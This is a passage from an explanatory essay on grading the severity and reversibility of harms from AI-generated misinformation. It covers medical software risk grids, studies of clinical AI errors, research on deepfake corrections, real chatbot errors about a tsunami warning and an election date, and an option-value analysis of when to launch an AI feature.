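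The other, older scheme is a grid from IMDRF (September 2014) for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. The grid assigns a category based on the patient's condition and the role of the information the software provides. Category IV has the greatest potential impact.

| Role of the information | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
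|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |
| Guides the next test or treatment | I | II | III |
| Only informs | I | I | II |

Information used to treat or diagnose leads to action immediately or soon, while information that only informs gives options or background without prompting such action. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. Software that reads brain scans to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in category IV, and an app that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper is in category III.

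Two further rules make the grid more cautious. If software is meant for several conditions, the manufacturer must use the highest category that applies. If people without medical training use it for a serious condition without professional support, the condition counts as critical. This second rule accounts for the user's knowledge, which the grid otherwise mostly leaves out. IMDRF lists 16 aspects of software and its use that can raise or lower the danger to patients, including how much the user depends on the output and whether they could spot an error. But only two broad factors determine the category, because a manufacturer's statement of intended use does not reveal the rest.

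The methotrexate example shows a weakness in the grid, because the definitions seem to allow two readings. Rheumatoid arthritis usually progresses slowly and isn't immediately life-threatening, so prescription software for it looks like a "serious" case, in category III. But an assessor could argue that the condition is critical because the danger comes from the drug, and an accurate dose is vital to avoid death.

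The 2014 grid is still current. IMDRF states that its 2025 guide supplements rather than replaces the grid, though it concedes in the guide that rigid categories may not always be possible or useful. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) is not meant to replace existing IMDRF documents either. None of these documents is law, and each country classifies devices under its own rules, although the FDA presents the grid on its website.

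The FDA is considering a similar approach for devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper that, according to the law firm Covington (2026), considers how strongly a tool directs the user towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself, together with the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Tools for patients may need stricter controls than tools for clinicians because patients are less able to recognise an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

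Any rules are probably some way off. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA (2026) took comments on it until 19 October. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. Consumer tools are spreading, but no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to a September report by MedTech Dive. Most people therefore ask about their health using products other than the ones regulators have graded most carefully.

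### Grading medical errors by harm

Both schemes sort products by what could go wrong. Researchers have also started to grade AI systems' errors by severity. A system that gets five out of 100 answers wrong scores 95 on an ordinary accuracy test, whether those mistakes are harmless or would each kill somebody.

The most detailed attempt to do better is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with tests from mid-2026. The team built 100 cases across ten specialties from real messages in which doctors at Stanford Health Care asked a specialist for advice about a patient, altering details so that nobody could identify the patients. They then listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three doctors independently rated each one for that case on a scale from 1 to 9.

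A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a harmful omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is a harmful commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 are uncertain and count as neither. The ends of the scale, 1 and 9, mark severe harm, and the researchers counted an error as severe only if all three doctors agreed.

This method accounts for context because the doctors rated each action for a particular patient. Sending someone to the emergency department would be right for a suspected stroke, but Wu and colleagues give it as an example of a harmful recommendation for a simple urinary infection.

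The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, which look up medical sources before they answer. If a doctor had followed the advice exactly, it could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. By comparison, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A definition of AI misinformation that covers only false statements would exclude them. If a chatbot discusses a patient's symptoms correctly but never mentions the one urgent test, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. The answer misleads only a reader who assumes it is complete, so even whether it counts as misinformation depends on the context. A specialist might treat it as a list of ideas, while a patient at home might assume it covers everything they need to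 do.

The figure for omissions may be too high. A language model matched each answer to the doctors' list of actions, and it often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a system might reasonably have left to the doctor. However, the matching model agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another, so the matching does not seem to have been unreliable.

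The study measured potential harm, and no patient acted on the advice. The raters came mainly from academic hospitals, and the cases were puzzling but rarely urgent, so the percentages may not apply to a routine appointment or a hospital ward. To calculate an overall score, the researchers weighted severe errors more heavily than moderate ones, and moderate ones more heavily than mild ones. No experiment can establish how many mild errors are as bad as one severe error, so the score depends on a value judgement of the kind that the argument from inductive risk describes.

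Wu and colleagues also tested how doctors use a model's advice. They gave 101 generalist doctors six cases each. The doctors worked on some without AI, some with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and others with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out good recommendations that the model had made, and they scored lower than the best models alone. If they had adopted everything the model suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's. A doctor's review can therefore remove good advice as well as bad, which matters when most severe errors are omissions.

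How much a model leaves out also depends on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in medical answers on a scale of 0 to 4. On one scenario about harm reduction, which means making a risky activity safer for people who will do it anyway, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five answers. Anthropic's Opus averaged 0, and models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Google averaged 0.2. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several scenarios in a group called "golden hour", the period just after an injury when quick treatment saves the most lives. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2, but its results are a reason not to judge a model's safety by its average score.

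Bad medical advice can cause psychological and financial harm as well as physical injury. The NOHARM raters were told to ignore financial harm, so they would judge an answer that sent a patient for an unaffordable scan only by its medical effects. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a panel of language models to grade medical answers on seven dimensions, including psychological and economic harm. This is much faster than asking doctors, but it uses models to rate how serious other models' mistakes are, a judgement for which NOHARM relied on people.

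### When the maker does not know the context

A medical device has a stated purpose and each NOHARM case describes a patient, but a general-purpose chatbot has neither. The same model may write a novel and answer a nurse's question, and its developer may not know which it is doing. This is a problem for Raman and colleagues' call for stricter limits on sensitive uses. They address it mainly to regulators and to model developers, who know least about how people will use a particular answer, rather than to the businesses that build products on the models.

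One solution is for the model to infer the context from the conversation. Somebody who writes "my father has just been given these tablets" has revealed the decision, the likely patient and the urgency. If the context is unclear, the model can ask whether anyone is about to take the drug. This takes little effort and works for people who use a chatbot directly. But users leave things out, and some lie. A worried daughter may type only "methotrexate dose arthritis", and somebody who wants fewer warnings may claim to be a nurse. Models may also misinterpret what users tell them. When Wu and colleagues changed details of their cases that should not have affected the advice, every model did worse. The experiment did not test how well models infer context, but a model that can be misled by irrelevant details will probably misjudge some users too.

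A second possibility is to leave the matter to the business that deploys the model. A hospital knows who its nurses are, which patients they treat and whether a pharmacist reviews the drug charts, so it can judge most parts of the context far better than the developer can. The NOHARM results offer some support for this. A prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. The researchers suggest this was probably because the companies behind those tools had already written careful instructions for medical use. But the clinical tools also search medical literature, so knowing the context may explain only part of their lead over the general models.

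Businesses also have reasons to describe the context favourably. Under the IMDRF grid, a company that says its software "informs" a doctor gets a lower category than one that says it diagnoses, even if busy doctors treat both outputs the same way. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect doctors to review every answer. But doctors are short of time, and they trust a system more the more often it is right. When somebody uses a chatbot app at home, no hospital is involved, and the company that made the model is usually the one deploying it.

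The most cautious approach is to assume the worst plausible use. IMDRF's rule that software for several conditions takes the highest category is a version of this. It works well for the methotrexate sentence, since giving everyone the correct weekly dose does the novelist no harm. But almost any subject has a deadly use, even houseplants, since some are poisonous. Applying the approach to everything would put nearly every answer in the top category, and the categories would no longer rank harms. The approach therefore depends on which uses count as plausible, and deciding that means guessing at the context again.

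A serious worst use does not always justify a refusal. In the NOHARM cases, doing nothing was more dangerous than following any of the models. That comparison only partly applies to refusals, because a doctor had already decided that these patients needed specialist advice, and a user who is refused may ask a pharmacist instead. Still, a user who has nobody else to ask may do nothing, and the refusal would count as a success under a policy that measures only false statements.

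The three approaches work best together. A developer can assume the worst plausible use for facts that could injure somebody quickly, such as doses and drug interactions, and check those facts more carefully instead of withholding them. A hospital that can show who its users are and what checks it has in place can then adjust the limits. Using the conversation to justify more caution is safer than using it to justify less, because a patient mistaken for a novelist may take methotrexate every day, while a novelist mistaken for a patient only reads an unnecessary warning. The model can still write a scene in which a fictional doctor gets the dose wrong, and add a note outside the story that the real dose is weekly.

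## What makes a harm reversible or irreversible

A patient who takes methotrexate every day because of a chatbot's mistake may recover completely or may die. Doctors can treat the overdose with folinic acid, which works best when started early. The harm's reversibility therefore depends partly on what happens after the false answer, such as how soon a nurse notices the patient's mouth ulcers.

Reversing a harm means restoring people to their earlier position. If it also meant undoing the past, every harm would be irreversible. A patient who leaves hospital with healthy bone marrow is back in the earlier position, but the weeks of illness still count towards how grave the harm was.

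### Restoration, compensation and cost

Restoration gives people back what they lost, while compensation gives them something else of value. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she can stop paying rent until her landlord fixes the boiler, and the landlord evicts her. A court could restore her position by returning the flat, or compensate her by awarding £5,000. The difference hardly matters if she can use the money to rent a similar flat on the same street, but it matters a lot if the old flat was next to the only school that would take her disabled son.

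Compensation doesn't make an injury reversible, even if the payment is large enough that the person who receives it feels no worse off overall. A violinist who lost a finger after bad medical advice might think £3 million a fair settlement, but she still couldn't play. Courts award money for such injuries because they can't restore what was lost. The UN definition of severity makes the same distinction between compensating for an injury and reversing it.

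Death can't be reversed at any price, but some other harms are irreversible only because nobody will pay to repair them. For example, if two million people see a false claim that a bakery poisoned its customers, someone could write to all of them, but at perhaps £5 a letter this would cost £10 million.

2,000,000 × £5 = £10,000,000

Suppose a chatbot makes a false claim about a bakery. The bakery can't afford to get a correction to everyone who saw the claim, and the company that runs the chatbot probably won't volunteer to pay for it. An assessor who calls the damage irreversible is therefore judging how much it is reasonable to spend on correcting it, and who should pay. That judgement can become outdated, for example if the company becomes able to send the correction as an app notification for almost nothing.

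### Degrees of reversibility

Most injuries are partly reversible. Suppose a drug error cuts a patient's kidney function from 100% to 40% of normal, and treatment brings it back to 85%. The patient has regained 45 of the 60 percentage points lost.

45 / 60 = 0.75

A figure such as "75% recovered" doesn't show how long the recovery took. If one patient recovers fully after ten years and another recovers 95% within a month, neither harm is clearly more reversible. It therefore makes sense to record the permanent loss and the recovery time separately.

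Reversibility also depends on who can undo the harm. A customer can cancel an order placed on a chatbot's advice, but usually needs a bank to recall a payment and a court to overturn a judgment. A harm that is reversible in principle may be permanent for someone who can't afford a lawyer.

A group can recover from a harm even if some of its members do not. Suppose a fake image of an explosion makes a company's share price fall from £10 to £9.70, and the price recovers ten minutes later. An investor who sold 100 shares at £9.70 is still £30 poorer.

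100 × (£10.00 − £9.70) = £30

The buyer of the shares gained the £30. Anyone who looked only at the share price would conclude that the image had done no lasting harm.

### How well corrections change beliefs

Reversing the harm from misinformation means correcting what people believe and undoing what they did because they believed it. Psychologists have found that misinformation often continues to affect people's reasoning after they have received a clear and credible correction. They call this the continued influence effect.

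Deepfakes seem to keep influencing people even when they know the videos are fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 participants in total. In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official apparently admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The table shows how many judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

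| Fake video | No warning | Told it was fake | Video with the confession obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, experiment 1 | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Official, experiment 2 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Influencer, experiment 3 | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

The warning helped, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the video. Some of them may have doubted the warning, but Clark and Lewandowsky found that between 45% and 54% of people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it.

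Many of these people held the belief only weakly. The average rating of the official's guilt in the first experiment was 0.87 on a scale from −3 to 3, where 1 meant "maybe yes". Because both the official and the scandal were fictional, some participants may also have accepted the confession as part of the story, just as people watching a crime film accept that a character is guilty even though an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out.

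A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants received a file on a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Viewers who read a warning beforehand were less inclined to blame the politician than unwarned viewers, but more inclined than people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. When viewers received both this information and the warning, the video still had about half the influence it had on unwarned viewers who saw a respected doctor make the accusation.

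One explanation is that a correction can leave a question unanswered. If the politician was not the driver, the participants do not know who was, and they find an accusation they know to be doubtful more satisfying than no answer. If this is right, corrections should work better when they supply a replacement. "The election is on 3 November, not 4 November" gives the correct date, whereas "this man did not do it" does not identify who did. Many chatbot errors concern dates, doses and procedures, so they may be easier to correct than accusations, although neither study tested that.

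Both studies showed the warning before the video, on its own screen, where it was hard to miss. Most real corrections come later. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, notes that a viral post can receive half of its engagement in under two hours. Suppose a post receives half of its remaining engagement every two hours. A fact-checker who attaches a correction after six hours would then be too late for seven-eighths of the total engagement.

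1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

By then, 87.5% of the engagement has happened, and those readers will see the correction only if they come back or someone notifies them.

Correcting a false belief may not repair the damage it caused. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment led by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam, with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some saw a fake speech in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol, or one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacked immigrants. Most viewers found the speeches hard to believe, yet they thought less of the politicians afterwards. Fact checks made the speeches even less believable but did not improve the politicians' reputations.

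The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, more because of the passage of time than the fact checks. But the fake speeches were wildly out of character, and a subtler fake might do more lasting damage. A week is also too short to show whether a small part of the damage is permanent, or whether a correction that works at first wears off later. And if a fake appears two days before an election, a recovery that takes a week comes too late to help the candidate.

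### When the belief has already led to action

How long a correction stays useful depends on what people do with the false belief. For voting information, it may be months. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put voters' questions about ten US states to six chatbots in June 2026. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, which the researchers thought could mislead people and affect their ability to vote. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, for instance by omitting a deadline. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or inaccurate.

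These rates may be higher than the national rates because the researchers picked states with recent rule changes or a history of controversy. They also asked each question only once per model and language, and they measured how often answers were wrong but not whether wrong answers led to lost votes.

In two answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave the date of the election as 4 November 2026, a day late. A voter who read this in June had almost five months to find out the real date. A voter who read it at noon on 3 November had a few hours, and by the next morning it was too late to vote. Other mistakes have to be corrected earlier. States United's *AI and Elections* says that outdated or incorrect information can make people miss a registration deadline, submit an incomplete application or go to the wrong polling place. Somebody at the wrong polling place at nine in the morning can still drive to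 the right one, but missing a registration deadline may rule out voting weeks before polling day.

If misinformation about the date causes someone to miss an election, no payment can restore their vote. A court can occasionally order a new election, but it won't do so for one person who got the date wrong. The loss is therefore irreversible, though it is small compared with a serious injury and rarely changes who wins.

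In an emergency, there is much less time to correct a false claim. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast on 29 July 2025, the authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2.43 p.m. Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, told users that the warning centre had cancelled it at 3.23 p.m. and that Hawaii was safe. The centre actually kept the warning in force until after 10.30 p.m., according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Four minutes after its false all-clear, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

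The waves reached Hawaii later that evening and did no major damage. If they had been larger, someone who trusted Grok and went back to the beach could have reversed that decision only before the water arrived. Beaty writes that in an emergency "eventually right" is "functionally wrong". This is true for people who must decide before the correction comes, but an accurate correction at five o'clock would still have helped anyone who had not yet left for the beach.

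A severe harm can also be largely reversible. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a case report, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, then began to hallucinate and tried to escape. He spent three weeks in hospital, partly in a psychiatric unit. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the normal upper limit.

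The body clears bromide once a person stops taking it, and fluids speed this up. The man's psychosis improved, and he was stable without medication two weeks after he left hospital. But he recovered partly because his doctors consulted poison specialists and made a diagnosis that is now rare. Someone with the same poisoning but no such hospital nearby might have fared much worse. The follow-up was short, and he cannot get back the three weeks he spent in hospital.

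The doctors never saw the conversation, so it is unclear how much of this was ChatGPT's fault. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man said he had read that the two could be swapped, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The advice may therefore have been accurate for cleaning and dangerous only when applied to food.

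Damage to a reputation is harder to reverse because other people have to change their minds. In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that Google's AI Overview had falsely described him as a sex offender. The Sipekne'katik First Nation, which had booked him for a concert, confronted him with the summary and cancelled, but later apologised publicly. MacIsaac says the summary drew on articles about another man with the same surname. According to a Canadian Press report published by CKOM, he is suing Google for $1.5 million, and no court has yet tested his claims.

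The apology corrected one organisation's belief, and a new booking could make up for the lost concert. The $1.5 million would compensate MacIsaac for the rest, but it wouldn't restore his reputation among people who saw the AI summary and never heard that it was wrong. He doesn't know who they are. A newspaper that libels somebody can print a correction for roughly the same readers, but an AI summary appears privately to whoever searches. Probably only Google could find and notify those people, so how much of the damage can be reversed depends heavily on what Google is willing or required to do.

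### Whether small falsehoods can add up

Thousands of falsehoods might together do lasting damage to trust, even if somebody corrects each one in time. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) describes how people may start to doubt all online videos, including authentic ones, as they learn how convincing fakes can be. Dishonest people can then dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage that legal scholars call the liar's dividend.

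Some experimental evidence supports this. When Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a real video of the official's confession without a warning, 89.7% judged him guilty because of it. A general reminder that deepfakes exist reduced this to 82.1%, and a false warning that this video was a deepfake reduced it to 65.8%. A politician with a real scandal to hide could exploit that 24-point difference by falsely calling the video a deepfake. Labels can also cause the opposite problem. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which people assumed that unlabelled content was accurate because other content was labelled as misleading.

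Lower trust is not always harmful. A person who used to believe every video and now checks the important ones is better informed. Lower trust does harm when people reject true information, such as a genuine evacuation order. Surveys that measure only how much people trust the news can't distinguish healthy caution from this harm. A better measure would be how well people tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

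Whether small losses accumulate depends on how much trust returns between them. Suppose each weekly batch of fake videos lowers a town's trust in its election office by 2 points, and half of the missing trust returns before the next batch. The loss grows from 2 points to 3, then 3.5, and levels off at 4.

2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4

Trust stays low while the videos keep coming, but the damage is reversible. If the videos stop, the loss halves each week and is below 0.1 points after six weeks. The damage would be partly irreversible if 5% of each week's new loss were permanent.

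0.05 × 2 × 52 = 5.2

After a year the town has permanently lost 5.2 points, and the loss keeps growing. In the first month the permanent loss would be only about 0.4 points, which would be easy to miss in a survey. Experiments lasting a few minutes or a week are therefore badly suited to measuring the permanent loss, which matters most. In the Hameleers experiment, a second viewing deepened the damage to Pelosi's reputation among American participants, so repetition can matter in the short term, but the damage still largely faded.

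Permanent damage is more plausible when misinformation erodes trust, because people accept corrections mainly from sources they trust. If residents of a town stop believing their election office, they will not believe its corrections either, so each new falsehood does more damage than the last and takes longer to repair. Lost trust can therefore make other harms less reversible, including harms unrelated to elections if people also stop listening to doctors or flood warnings.

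Evidence that this is happening because of AI is thin. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of deepfake research, notes that much of the literature speculates about harm to society. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* covers people who used chatbots to learn about politics, including the roughly one in eight voters who did so around the 2024 general election. It reports little evidence that the chatbots left people less informed. That finding is about knowledge, so it might not reflect a slow decline in trust. Still, if chatbots were steadily misinforming voters, a large study of political knowledge would probably show it.

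### Duseja's irreversibility threshold

*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) argues that governments need an explicit threshold beyond which they stop relying on repair alone. The paper calls this threshold the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline and applies it to synthetic misinformation, defamation by AI and job losses from automation. It defines a harm as "effectively irreversible" if people or institutions cannot feasibly be restored to "functional equivalence" within a period that matters to governments.

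A harm crosses the baseline when it meets three conditions:

- **Non-restorability:** nobody can get the affected system working as well as it did before.
- **Relational depth:** the harm changes whom people trust, or how much standing institutions have, across many decisions.
- **Diffusion:** the harm spreads through networks faster than anyone can contain or correct it.

The worry about synthetic misinformation is that convincing falsehoods spread so widely, and corrections work so poorly, that a population never returns to its earlier beliefs. Duseja's proposed response depends on whether the harm is reversible and how far it spreads. If it is reversible, ordinary remedies such as fines and product updates apply. If it is irreversible but local, the company is strictly liable, meaning it pays whether or not it was at fault. If it is irreversible and systemic, Duseja wants safeguards in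 place beforehand, including human oversight that leaves a record, limits on how uncertain a system may be when making some decisions, interfaces that slow users down, and technology that shows where content came from.

"Functional equivalence" is a sensible standard, under which a harm has been reversed once society works as well as it did before. A town has recovered from a false rumour if people vote on the right day and leave when the flood siren sounds, even if some of their beliefs have changed. A society can also meet the standard by working equally well in a different way, for instance if people now trust only signed videos instead of all videos.

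The time limit is a bigger problem. If a politician's reputation takes six years to recover, the damage counts as irreversible over a four-year term but reversible over ten years. For a tsunami warning, the relevant period is a few hours. A government using the baseline would have to choose a period for each type of harm, and that choice could determine whether the harm counts as reversible.

The diffusion condition is also a doubtful sign of irreversibility. A rumour can spread faster than any correction and still be forgotten within days. Fast spread makes the damage harder to repair at the time, but it doesn't show that the damage will last.

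The baseline also sorts harms by type more than by severity. If ten people had drowned in Hawaii because of Grok's answer, their deaths would be irreversible, but they might count as local and lead only to strict liability. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful in advance, but the payment compensates the families and doesn't undo the deaths. Preventive safeguards seem at least as appropriate for a drowning as for a gradual decline in trust.

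A more basic difficulty is knowing whether a society has passed a point of no return. A fall in trust would not be enough evidence, because it might be temporary or have another cause, such as a real scandal. Researchers would need measurements from before the fall and a comparison with similar places where people saw less synthetic misinformation. They would also need to see whether trust recovered once the supply of fakes dropped or someone made a serious attempt to repair the damage. A recovery would show that the harm was reversible. The case for irreversibility would be strong if trust stayed low for years despite well-funded repair attempts in several places, and people kept ignoring accurate warnings.

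Nobody can observe that trust will never return, and waiting for proof would delay safeguards until they were too late. Earlier signs might be more useful. In ecology, a lake or forest that takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances may be close to collapse. Researchers could look for the same pattern in trust by surveying the same people before and after each widely seen fake. If trust in an election office recovered within a week of the first fake but took two months after the tenth, that would be a reason to act without waiting for proof of permanent damage.

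## Why irreversible harms should weigh more, and the objections

In assessing misinformation, Raman and colleagues apply the principle that an irreversible harm is worse than a reversible one that is alike in all other respects. Suppose two patients lose the same amount of hearing because a chatbot gave wrong doses. One took too much aspirin, and her hearing comes back a few days after she stops. The other received too much gentamicin, an antibiotic that can kill cells in the inner ear, and those cells do not grow back. Nearly everyone would say that his injury is worse.

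The claim leaves open how much worse the permanent loss is. It also ranks harms rather than decisions, so it can't settle by itself whether a company should release the chatbot. There are four main arguments for giving irreversible harms extra weight, but not all of them support this claim.

### Four arguments

The simplest argument is that a harm is worse the longer it lasts, and irreversible harms last longer than reversible ones. If the aspirin patient recovers after five days and the gentamicin patient lives for another 30 years, his loss lasts more than 2,000 times as long as hers.

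30 × 365 / 5 = 2,190

Irreversible harms do not always last longer than reversible ones, though. Permanent deafness may last a few months in somebody who is dying, while a cataract may blind somebody for 20 years if she can't get the short operation that would remove it. On this argument, a harm is worse if it lasts longer, and irreversibility is only a good predictor of how long it will last.

Another argument is that people who injure others should give back what the injury took, with compensation as second best. When the injury is irreversible, they can only compensate, so they still owe something however much they pay.

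An economist might object that if the violinist who lost a finger thinks £3 million is a fair settlement, then the money makes up for the loss. But the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that people often trade different things without treating them as interchangeable. A limit on what someone will spend to keep up a friendship does not make the friend equivalent to the money. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable, meaning that they differ in kind and not just in amount. Incommensurable goods are not infinitely valuable, and he concedes that the idea is hard to turn into a rule.

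The argument for giving irreversible harms extra weight applies only to losses with no close substitute, such as the loss of hearing or the death of a relative. If a chatbot's cleaning advice ruins a fridge, the damage is permanent, but the owner can buy another of the same model.

A third argument applies to falsehoods in particular. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a conviction under a state law that, according to the National Constitution Center, made it a crime to knowingly join an organisation that called for political change through crime or violence. Justice Louis Brandeis agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, excerpted in First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks*. He argued that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". Only an emergency could justify repression,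 meaning a danger so close that the harm might come before people could discuss the matter fully.

For AI systems, the argument would be that correcting a false answer, the normal remedy, works only if the correction arrives before the harm or somebody can undo the harm. When a harm is fast and irreversible, neither is possible, so the only option is to prevent the false answer. For example, mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner releases chlorine gas. If a chatbot tells someone that this is safe, nobody is likely to correct it in the next 30 seconds.

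Brandeis was limiting what a government may punish, and a company that makes its chatbot decline a question isn't sending anyone to prison, so his standard does not apply directly. The point about time still does. But it also protects a good deal of misinformation. Suppose a false claim that a supplement prevents dementia leads people to neglect their blood pressure for 20 years. The damage may be irreversible, but doctors have 20 years to answer the claim, and on Brandeis's reasoning they should do that instead of suppressing it. (Corrections often fail to change what people believe, so this is less reassuring than he might have hoped.)

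The last argument is that a company usually knows less about an AI product's harms when it releases the product than it will a year later, and it can act on what it learns only if it can still stop those harms. The chance to act on new knowledge is valuable, so a decision that removes it has a downside even if nobody has been hurt yet.

### Option value

Economists worked out how to measure that cost in the 1970s, in disputes about forests. They call it option value, or quasi-option value when distinguishing it from an older concept based on people's dislike of risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave one of the original accounts. In Sunstein's retelling, an authority must decide whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it, without yet knowing what each use will be worth. *Investment decisions under uncertainty*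 (Henry, 1974) examined a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

The proof is short. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out with two periods. If the authority clears the forest in period one, it is stuck with that choice in period two. If it keeps the forest, it can choose again, and by then it will know what preservation (P) and logging (L) are worth. Let B be the benefit of having the forest in period one, and let E[ ] be the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An authority that keeps the forest and expects to choose after learning should value that plan at:

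With learning: B + E[max(P, L)]

Many analysts instead replace the uncertain benefits with their averages and pick whichever use looks better today:

Without learning: B + max(E[P], E[L])

The expected value of a decision can never be lower when the authority learns more before making it. Suppose preservation is worth 0 and logging is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Logging is worth 0 on average, so an authority that decides without knowing which value is correct expects 0 either way. An authority that finds out first will log only if logging is worth +10.

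0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The option value is the difference between the two, here 5. It doesn't depend on risk aversion. Henry proved that authorities who work with averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The same reasoning applies to an AI product. Suppose a company has built a feature that answers health questions. There is an 80% chance that the feature is good and would give users 6 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is bad, perhaps because it misses a rare drug interaction, and would do 20 units of harm in each period. Tests will show which it is at the end of period one, whether or not the company has launched it.

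If the company launches now, its expected result in period one is slightly positive.

0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8

The expected result in period two depends on whether withdrawing a bad feature stops the harm. If it does, the company keeps the feature only if it is good, and the expected result is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If it doesn't, because users keep following the bad advice or have permanent injuries, the expected result is 0.8, as in period one. If the company waits, it gets nothing in period one and then launches only if the feature is good.

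| | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, withdrawal stops the harm | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Launch now, withdrawal does not stop the harm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Wait for the tests | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The company should therefore launch now if withdrawal stops the harm, since 5.6 is more than 4.8, and wait if it does not. An analyst who only asked whether the benefits of launching exceeded the harms would approve the launch in both cases, because 1.6 is positive. That analyst would be wrongly comparing launching now only with never launching, when the company could also launch later.

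Waiting is worth 3.2 more than an irreversible launch. A company that waits expects 4.8 in period two with the test results, but only 0.8 if it launches blindly then, so the results are worth 4.0. Waiting also means giving up an expected 0.8 in period one, which leaves a net gain of 3.2. Fisher's formula for option value gives the 4.0, while the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, prefers the 3.2.

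The company should also be more confident before it launches a feature it can't undo. With these payoffs, the chance that the feature is good should be above about 87%, compared with about 77% for a feature it can undo. The 80% in the example is therefore high enough only if the company can undo the feature.

Withdrawing the bad feature prevents further harm but doesn't repair the harm already done. If the feature kills a patient in period one, that death is part of the 20 units of harm in both versions of the launch. Option value therefore depends on whether the company can change course, not on whether the victims can recover.

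The case for launching now also depends on whether the company would withdraw a bad feature. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, on whether to halt a project while officials studied its environmental effects. Breyer argued that officials are less likely to abandon a project that is nearly finished than one they have just started. A company with a successful product and millions of users may be similarly reluctant. In the example, launching now beats waiting only if the chance that the company would withdraw a bad feature is above 80%.

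5.6 − 0.2 × 20 × 0.2 = 4.8

In that calculation, a 20% chance that the company keeps a bad feature running is enough to cancel the advantage of launching early.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Waiting has option value only if the company learns something in the meantime. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Without the tests, a company that waited would launch in period two knowing no more than before and expect 0.8, so it would do better to launch at once and expect 1.6, even if the harm were irreversible.

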